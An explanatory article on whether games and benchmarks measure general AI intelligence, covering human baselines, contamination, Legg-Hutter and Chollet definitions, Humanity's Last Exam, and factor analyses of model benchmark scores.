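# Games and Benchmarks as Measures of General AI Capability, and the Record of Forecasts That AI Would Surpass Humans at Them

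## Why games, drawing and driving are used to test machine intelligence

Computer scientists wrote game-playing programs before artificial intelligence (AI) was a field, because they wanted to know whether a machine could do something that seemed to take intelligence. They started with chess and checkers. Backgammon, poker, Go and video games followed, and later proposals included Pictionary, charades and driving a car. Most of these proposals assume that because a person needs general intelligence to do the task well, a machine that does it well must have some too. Many also include a forecast that machines will beat people at the task by a certain year, or will not do so for decades.

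The remaining questions are whether the forecasts came true and whether such tests are valid measures of general intelligence, meaning the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including new ones, as opposed to skill at one task. A correct forecast of the year AI would surpass humans at chess, for example, would not show whether chess measures anything beyond skill at chess.

### Benchmarks and the appeal of games

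A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. The practice is older than its use in AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts that computer buyers in the 1960s and 1970s ran the same program on several machines to decide which to buy. From the mid-1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar scheme, in which all competitors trained their systems on the same public data and a referee scored the entries. Researchers could then check an idea every hour, instead of getting results about twice a year.

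A game's rules fix what counts as winning, and its score records how well a player did. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists many other advantages. The rules of Go fit in a few lines, yet the game is very deep. A good scoring system separates a bad player from a hopeless one and a master from an expert, so a learning program gets useful feedback from the start. Games also run fast, and one competition used a version of Super Mario Bros. that could run a couple of hundred games per second.

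Speed is an important reason to use games. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) describes starting a doctorate with robots that were supposed to learn from their mistakes. Each robot would have needed thousands of attempts at each task, and each attempt would have taken a few minutes. Batteries also ran down and parts broke, so Togelius switched to video games.

Games also provide human players to compare a program with. Millions of people play chess, and many of them have ratings. *Learning to Play* (2026) points to the Elo system, which calculates a player's strength from the results of games against other rated players. A program can be rated in the same way, so anyone can see where it ranks. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could understand the result without reading a technical paper.

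Schaul and colleagues report that after this result, nearly all commentators concluded that chess did not require intelligence, because a simple search procedure and a massive database could win at it.

### From the board to the sketchpad and the road

Togelius concluded that board games such as chess exercise only a narrow range of human thinking skills. In chess, the pieces stand on a grid, both players see the whole board, and the rules for moving each piece stay the same. Researchers who wanted a more demanding test therefore looked for tasks that involve perception, everyday knowledge, other people, and surprises.

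In Pictionary, one player draws a word or phrase and a partner tries to guess it. Many words have no obvious picture, so the drawer has to suggest them indirectly, for example by drawing a school bus next to a book for "textbook". The guesser then has to work out why the bus is there. Charades replaces drawing with mime. A player who mimes cycling past the moon to convey the film *E.T.* relies on the others having seen it. In both games, players need some ability to infer what their partners know or are thinking, which psychologists call theory of mind.

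In February 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Iconary, an online version of Pictionary in which a program called AllenAI draws or guesses with a human partner. Players build pictures from about 1,200 icons. The institute's *About Iconary* page credited the program with "common sense reasoning", and KUOW, a Seattle radio station, reported that the game requires abstract thought. Axios' *AI takes on a children's game* described common sense as a step toward machines that match or surpass human capabilities. Ali Farhadi, who led the team, told GeekWire that Pictionary was "a perfect testbed" because playing it well requires understanding how a teammate thinks and predicting their next move. He also expected it to outlast chess, Go and StarCraft as a research tool. The Independent's *Artificial intelligence learns 'deep thoughts' by playing Pictionary*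 took its headline from his remark that the system seemed to connect with his deep thoughts.

Not everyone agreed. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, told Axios that the program was closer to the auto-complete on a phone, which guesses the next word without much grasp of the world. The reporter's own game gives George some support. Asked to draw "couple buying a car", the reporter placed two men, a dollar bill and a car. AllenAI could not guess the phrase, even after a wedding ring appeared between the men, but got it at once when a woman replaced one of them. That looks like a program that had learned which icons go together in the human games it trained on. It is only one game, though, and a person with narrow experience might have stumbled in the same place. (Two years later skilled human players still beat the institute's models on unfamiliar words, most clearly at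 drawing, as Clark, Salvador and colleagues (2021), in *Iconary*, reported.)

Driving is used to test machine intelligence because drivers must deal with the unexpected. In The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell imagines a driver who rounds a bend and finds something in the road. The driver would carry on over a paper bag but swerve around broken glass, and would brake for a dog but not for a flock of pigeons, which will fly off. No list of rules covers every such object, and people manage by knowing what things are and how they behave. Mitchell thought then that the lack of this common sense would probably be the main obstacle to widespread use of fully autonomous cars.

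### Three claims that people run together

A headline saying that AI has beaten humans at some game tends to leave readers with three beliefs at once:

- The AI beats people at this task.
- The task needs general intelligence in people.
- The AI therefore has general intelligence.

A machine can outperform people at a task without having the general abilities they use to do it. A pocket calculator, for example, beats nearly everyone at long multiplication. People who multiply large numbers draw on general abilities: they learned the method at school, they hold intermediate results in memory, and they notice when an answer looks absurd. According to Schaul and colleagues, arithmetic skill was once a common indicator of human intelligence. Yet a calculator cannot learn a card game or read a map. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in Axios' *AI's flawed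 human yardstick* (2024) that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that bats interpret sonar better than people do.

So both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because people may need general intelligence for a task that a machine can do some other way. The argument works only if nothing can do the task without general intelligence. That is plainly untrue of arithmetic. For Pictionary or driving it was a reasonable guess in 2019, and the way to check it is to build a machine that does the task and see what else the machine can do.

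A machine that wins may still have general intelligence. Schaul and colleagues complain that once a program solves a problem, people decide the problem never required intelligence. This complaint is fair against critics who dismiss every success in advance. It is weaker against someone who asks for further evidence, because the calculator example shows that a single success is weak evidence.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car, but that a self-driving car does not need such intelligence. If Brooks is right, failure at driving is evidence against a claim of general intelligence, but success is not enough to establish one.

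A person's test score is usually evidence of abilities beyond the test. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably also read a contract, because the same study produced both abilities. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that this link is missing for AI, so that a language model's exam score measures only performance on the exam. That seems too strong, since a calculator that multiplies correctly will almost certainly add correctly too, and its score is therefore some evidence about other tasks. Researchers can measure how well a modern AI system's score on one task predicts its performance on others.

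Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written quiz on the highway code, for instance, has poor construct validity as a test of steering. AI researchers have often neglected construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly for language models, and found that many had either no definition of the ability they were meant to test or a contested one. Only about half of the papers discussed validity at all.

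### What it means to beat humans

Even the modest claim that an AI beats people at a task is incomplete without specifying which people. The human baseline is the human score that an AI's score is compared with, such as the median score of 200 office workers on the same puzzles. The choice of baseline can determine whether the AI counts as better than people. Suppose seven people play an unfamiliar video game with 100 levels and clear 0, 0, 5, 60, 62, 65 and 95 of them. An AI that clears 64 beats the median player but not the best one.

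| Human baseline | Levels cleared | The AI's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best player | 95 | 31 below |
| Median player | 60 | 4 above |
| Average of all seven | 41 | 23 above |

The average is so low because two players cleared nothing. They may have found the game hard, or got bored and left. Without them, the average rises to about 57, which cuts the AI's lead from 23 levels to about 7, though the AI played no differently. If only the three strongest players had been recruited, the median would be 65, and the same AI performance would fall below it.

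"Superhuman" therefore means scoring above a stated human baseline on a stated task. The AI in the example is superhuman against the median player but not against the best one, so the word is not useful without the task and baseline. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, using the same instructions and tools for both, and reporting the share of adults each system outperforms. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) is more pessimistic and argues that AI systems differ so much from people, and from each other, that no game can offer a fair contest of intelligence.

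Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level. Such a system could learn bookkeeping, pick up a new board game and plan a house move, each about as well as an ordinary adult. Definitions vary, and some are much more demanding than others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent on its scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other definitions based on work, such as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and available tools. Two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may be using different definitions.

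Scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the people in the comparison. Saturation occurs when the top systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. If five programs all clear 99 of a game's 100 levels, their scores don't show which is best. Contamination occurs when an AI system's training data includes test items or close copies of them, for example because developers copied a public website that contained a puzzle and its solution. The system may then be recalling the answer instead of working it out. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets for this reason.

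The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. A model shown only the current screen of a video game might do much better with a harness that also keeps notes on every earlier move. *AI GameStore* (2026) identifies the slowness of AI models as an obstacle to testing them on real-time games. A harness that freezes the game while the model computes removes the time pressure that human players face. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit that this is rather like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

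Forecasts raise a similar problem of wording. Resolution is the decision, by stated criteria, on whether a forecast event happened. In 2019, when a claim was circulating that a million self-driving Tesla taxis would be on the road by 2020, Brooks proposed counting, on December 31, 2020, only cars that had no human safety driver, carried paying members of the public to destinations of their choice, and shared regular streets with ordinary traffic. Without such criteria, a car with an employee ready at the wheel could be counted as a driverless taxi, and both sides could claim to have been right.

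## Arguments for and against games as measures of general intelligence

Whether a game can measure general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined, and psychologists have never agreed on a definition. François Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions in 1986. Computer scientists needed more exact definitions to test machines, so some wrote theirs as formulas. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure an agent's success across as many environments as possible, regardless of how it acquired the ability to succeed. Chollet also takes into account how much practice and built-in knowledge that success required.

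### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter start by defining intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. At each turn the environment produces an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Nearly any game or exam fits this scheme. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes its guess.

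The formula for an agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of at most 1.
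- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string generally has no such shortcut.
- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
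- Σ (sigma) adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

In effect, the agent plays every game that a computer could run, and simple games count most. The games cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple games more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

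Suppose a complicated board game needs a 20-bit program and three guessing games need 10 bits each (real programs are far longer). A specialist that plays the board game perfectly but earns no reward elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. A generalist that earns a tenth of the reward in each guessing game scores 3 × 0.1 × 2⁻¹⁰, about 300 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because the crude program earns some reward almost everywhere. They note that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

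Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because doing so requires finding the shortest program for each environment. That would mean running all the shorter programs to see what they produce, but some never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Researchers can therefore only approximate K, the length of the shortest program, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, which could change how agents rank.

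A finite set of games covers only a few terms of the infinite sum that defines universal intelligence, Υ. Since no reward is negative, the weighted scores on those games give a lower bound for Υ, but the bound is too low to be useful. A game that fits in one kilobyte takes about 8,000 bits, which guarantees it a weight of only 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, a decimal that starts with more than 2,400 zeros. Most of the weight falls on tiny environments that people wouldn't play as games. Game benchmarks also tend to weight every game equally. A high average over 100 games is therefore evidence about those games and similar ones, but it doesn't estimate universal intelligence.

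Critics also object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet objects to any absolute scale, because human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that a test has to start from some range of tasks, and that the tasks people care about are the only range anyone can sensibly assess. That seems right for a debate about human-level AI, since the question already refers to people.

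### Skill for a given amount of practice

In 2019, Chollet mainly objected to laboratories measuring progress by beating champions at games, because developers can produce skill at any game they know in advance by building in their own knowledge of it or supplying enormous amounts of training data. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, that program could master any video game and still be unable to do anything else.

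Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from the training. With the subscripts simplified, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

T is a task, θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω (omega) is the value that the tester places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and P with the subscript C is the probability of that course. The fraction contains the new idea:

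- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system holds before training starts.
- E, for experience, is the amount of relevant and new information that the system receives in training. A repeat of something already learned adds nothing, but a slow learner that needs a lesson 100 times has all 100 counted against it.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system's starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the training do not supply.

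To illustrate GD, suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the test then includes −0.1 labeled "true", that rule fails, but a learner that stored both examples and used the label of the nearer one would get it right. GD and the other quantities in Chollet's measure depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute the measure exactly either. In practice, it is useful as a guide to what a test should control for.

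Suppose a person and a program reach the same score in a new maze game. The person practised for 10 hours and the program for 10,000 years of simulated play, or about 88 million hours. A scoreboard shows a tie. The program's practice was 8.8 million times as long, but most of those hours would have taught it nothing new, so the gap in Chollet's terms is much smaller. With invented values, the sum might go like this:

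| | Person, 10 hours | Program, 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill reached | 1 | 1 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Priors | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| Skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.5 | 0.02 |

By this calculation, the person is 25 times as efficient as the program. The program scores lower partly because it had to repeat the same lessons many times, and partly because its training had already covered nearly everything in the test. A tester who cannot measure any of these values can still redesign the maze and see whether the person and the program can solve the new version.

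The row for priors is the hardest to fill in. A 30-year-old has spent about 175,000 waking hours among walls, doors and moving objects. Chollet proposes using tasks that need only the knowledge infants seem to be born with, such as object persistence, the idea that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. A language model trained on much of the internet starts with far more knowledge, and nobody can say how much of it is relevant to a particular game.

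Chollet's example of skill gained through extensive training is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. This is good evidence against crediting Five with general ability, but it does not show that later systems have the same weakness. Chollet allowed that they might not, but insisted that another victory over champions could not prove that they lacked it.

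Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is also open to question. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. An employer choosing a program to do the accounts would want the adult's kind of competence and might not care how much training it took. Chollet presents his definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition.

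### Every game that people could enjoy

*AI GameStore* keeps the breadth of Legg and Hutter's proposal but weights each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on, instead of by how short its program is. It covers all the games that people could design for one another, which it calls the "Multiverse of Human Games". A machine would learn a representative sample of these games, with as much playing time as a typical person gets.

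One argument for using games to measure general intelligence is that people design and hand down games to prepare themselves for life. Over generations, games have come to include miniature versions of war, trade, navigation and friendship. On this view, the whole collection of games contains the skills people need in the world, so a machine that excels across it has human-like general intelligence.

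Some evidence supports the claim that games are practice for life. Many animal species play, and studies link video games with better attention and spatial reasoning. This suggests that games exercise useful skills, but not that they exercise all of them. People also play to pass the time, and companies design games to sell, so games may leave out activities that take ability but that few people would enjoy simulating faithfully, such as nursing a sick parent or seeing a ten-year project through.

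A defender of games as a measure of general intelligence can answer that people could make an enjoyable game out of almost anything. But if every human activity can be made into a game, excelling at all games means excelling at everything people do. The claim that this shows general intelligence is then true almost by definition, and it no longer helps a tester decide which 100 games to use.

Games also suit human bodies and tastes. They assume a pair of hands and human reaction times, and they rarely ask a player to remember thousands of items. A machine could lose because its vision is slow, or win because it can easily memorise a deck of cards. Chollet would accept the human frame of reference but object to games that use learned symbols, because a fair test should not require knowing what an arrow or a written word means. *AI GameStore* claims to measure only human-like intelligence,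 so this bias towards people matters less there than in a test of whether a machine could run a power grid.

Selecting games by popularity is a more serious source of bias. The researchers started with the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, 7,500 chart places in all, and added 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used a language model to check whether a person could play each game within a few minutes, whether simple browser code could reproduce it, whether it had a numerical score, and whether it needed special knowledge, as poker does. This left 100 games. Each filter is practical, but together they remove most games that involve long-term planning, negotiation or physical skill. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining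 games are mainly casual digital ones that people learn quickly.

This bias makes failure more informative than success. The best model scored less than a tenth of the human median. That score is evidence of a real gap, because ordinary players learn these games in two minutes and the researchers did not choose them to be hard for AI. A model that matched people on all 100 games would have shown only that it was good at short, popular games.

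### Performance, process and uneven skills

Some critics say that a score records what a system did but not how. Chollet gives the example of an engineer who works out how to solve one type of intelligence-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program. The program gets full marks, but the intelligence was the engineer's, and the program has no more of it than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. On this view, people who complain that critics keep changing the standard for intelligence have mistaken the intelligence of the researchers who wrote a chess program for intelligence in the program itself.

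Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities and place no limits on how the agent works internally. They give an example of how a single result can mislead. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player keeps a note by answering yes. A sensible player has noticed the pattern by the thirteenth note, says yes, and is shot. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore measure intelligence by average performance across many environments.

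This answer works if there are many games and the developers have not seen them, because no engineer can prepare a separate solution for each one. It is weaker when the type of game is public, because developers can then prepare for that type. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose format was already public while Anthropic was developing the model.

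Another objection is that skills which go together in people need not go together in machines. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Someone who runs fast can probably also swim and do sit-ups better than average, because all three depend on the same heart and lungs. The same inference fails for a motorcycle, which is faster than any runner but can't do sit-ups.

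Current AI models have uneven skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the remaining mistakes involved vision. Leading models make these mistakes at a time when AI is also producing new mathematical proofs, and a person who could produce such proofs would be very unlikely to miscount mugs.

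None of this proves that machine skills are unrelated. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for "Shock Value", meaning how surprising a leading model's failure would be, so their exam probably makes the models look more uneven than a random set of easy tasks would.

### Tests built from what AI gets wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is the best-known example of this kind of selection. It was meant as a much harder replacement for benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad academic test on which leading models already scored over 90 percent. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, with $500,000 in prizes on offer. One question was how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

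Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to test each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, which went to expert reviewers. The final exam has 2,500 questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers also removed questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, if a manual check confirmed that the answer was easy to find.

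At the exam's launch, the best score was 8.3 percent, by OpenAI's o1, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. On the final 2,500 questions, scores ranged from 2.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 13.4 percent for its o3-mini, which took only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say that these low scores were "partially by design". To see how strongly the design can affect scores, suppose models A and B can each answer 8,000 of 10,000 candidate questions. The organisers discard every question A can answer, which leaves 2,000. A now scores zero, while B scores 50 percent if it can answer half of the remaining questions. The scores differ by 50 percentage points even though both models could answer the same number of candidate questions, and A's zero doesn't reflect the 80 percent of the original pool it could answer.

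The same filter distorts measures of overconfidence. Phan and colleagues report that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But even a model that is right nine times out of ten when it gives 90 percent confidence will look very overconfident on the exam if the organisers keep only the questions it got wrong. Some of the reported overconfidence was surely real, but the exam is a poor way to measure how much.

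Scores have since risen a long way. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, and they came close. According to Live Science, the record as of February 12, 2026 was 48.4 percent, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields. In later runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4 percent. That ranking does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

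The organisers have a good reason for filtering out questions that models could answer, since exams like MMLU were already saturated. Filtering lowered the scores of the models used to screen the questions, so 2.7 percent was weak evidence of ignorance. It cannot raise a later model's score, so 61.4 percent is fairly strong evidence of expert knowledge. A high score could still come from training for the test, which the University of Sydney article compares to students cramming for an exam. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this. Even without such training, a high score would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research, or AGI, according to Phan and colleagues.

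A collection of games would have the same flaw if its makers kept only the games that current models lose. It would measure the gap between those models and people on those games, and that gap could shrink quickly without much change in general ability.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The problems described so far are common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of construct validity by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the 445. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

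About a fifth of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 47.8 percent used a definition that other researchers would contest. In 61.2 percent of cases, the ability combined several others, and the review recommends measuring them separately. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

About 12 percent of the benchmarks in the review relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27 percent did so in part. The review gives the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success there does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

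Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real lead from luck. About a third reported a human baseline, and a similar share compared the benchmark with others meant to measure the same thing. This comparison is a standard check in psychology, where a valid test should agree with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts that check to 56 AI benchmarks.

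The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that need audio or video, so it provides little direct evidence about real-time games.

The review's criteria still apply to games. *AI GameStore* does better than most of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in several ways, because it has a human baseline, reports error margins and keeps 90 percent of its games private. Its main weaknesses are the kind the review found most often. It tries to measure "human-like general intelligence", a contested bundle of abilities, using games that were popular, short and easy to rebuild.

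## Whether a score on one test predicts scores on others

A test of general ability should predict a system's scores on other tests. Psychologists call the common factor in people's test scores *g*, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces to Charles Spearman's work in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Typically, *g* accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores.

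### Factor analysis on a small example

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. It starts from correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they show no such trend. Suppose five programs take four tests:

| Program | Algebra | Coding | Reading | Maze game |
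| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

1. Put all the tests on the same scale, so that each has the same average and spread. These four already match.
2. Correlate every pair of tests. Algebra correlates at 0.9 with both coding and reading, which correlate at 0.7 with each other. The maze game correlates at only 0.3 with algebra, 0.4 with coding and 0.1 with reading.
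3. Find the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between programs as possible. If algebra has a weight of 1, coding gets 0.95, reading 0.90 and the maze game 0.43.
4. Work out how much variation that sum captures. Here it is 70 percent.
5. Subtract it and look for patterns in what remains. Researchers usually keep a further component only if it is larger than random numbers would produce.

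Program D comes second on the weighted sum but last at the maze game, so a strong common component does not guarantee a good prediction for every test. The 70 percent figure also depends on the choice of tests, and rises to 89 percent without the maze game.

Strictly, these steps describe principal component analysis. Factor analysis sets aside variation specific to a single test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

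### One ability or several

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82 percent of the variation, which the researchers named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word of a text). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modeling, which would be odd if a single ability determined both. However, 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly, though a second statistical method produced nearly the same grouping.

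Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found something closer to a single ability. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 66 percent of the variation in scores. A smaller factor covered knowledge and reading.

Those figures are higher than the human ones partly because some of the tests had thousands of questions, so luck had little effect on the scores, and because none tested spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence because high scores might reflect what the models had already learned, not an ability to solve new problems.

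The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study that used a looser rule and found eight factors in scores from 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, set out the method. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

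$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If its capability is two points above the difficulty, it should score 88 percent when *a* is 1, but only 60 percent when *a* is 0.2. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they have few benchmarks in common.

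The formula determines the size of a step on this scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index also assumes a single dimension of capability, so the single number it gives each model is not evidence that a single ability exists.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested that assumption with a principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variation in scores, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. Balrog, a set of video games, had a weight of 0.27, as high as some of the question-and-answer tests. Epoch lacked some benchmark scores for many models and estimated them from the scores of similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they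 are.

A much weaker second component gave positive weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component gave one of its larger weights to a benchmark based on Factorio, a video game about building factories. Two game benchmarks can therefore reflect different mixtures of ability.

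Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

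### Prediction after allowing for release date

New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, which is enough to make scores on different tests correlate. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category such as coding and 0.68 across categories. It warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of model release dates tend to show higher correlations.

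Krakauer measured the effect on 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90 percent of the variation. After Krakauer subtracted the score expected for each model's release date, it explained 77 percent, which is still a large common component.

Krakauer also argues that models have recently become more specialised, because the first component explained 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks in 2023 and early 2024 but only 64 percent from September 2024. The later figure comes from four models, too few to establish a trend. Another argument is that after the common component was removed from five benchmarks, the average correlation between them was −0.24. But the five had almost equal weights, so removing the component is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining values must then add up to about zero, which with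 five benchmarks produces an average correlation of around −0.25 whether or not models specialise.

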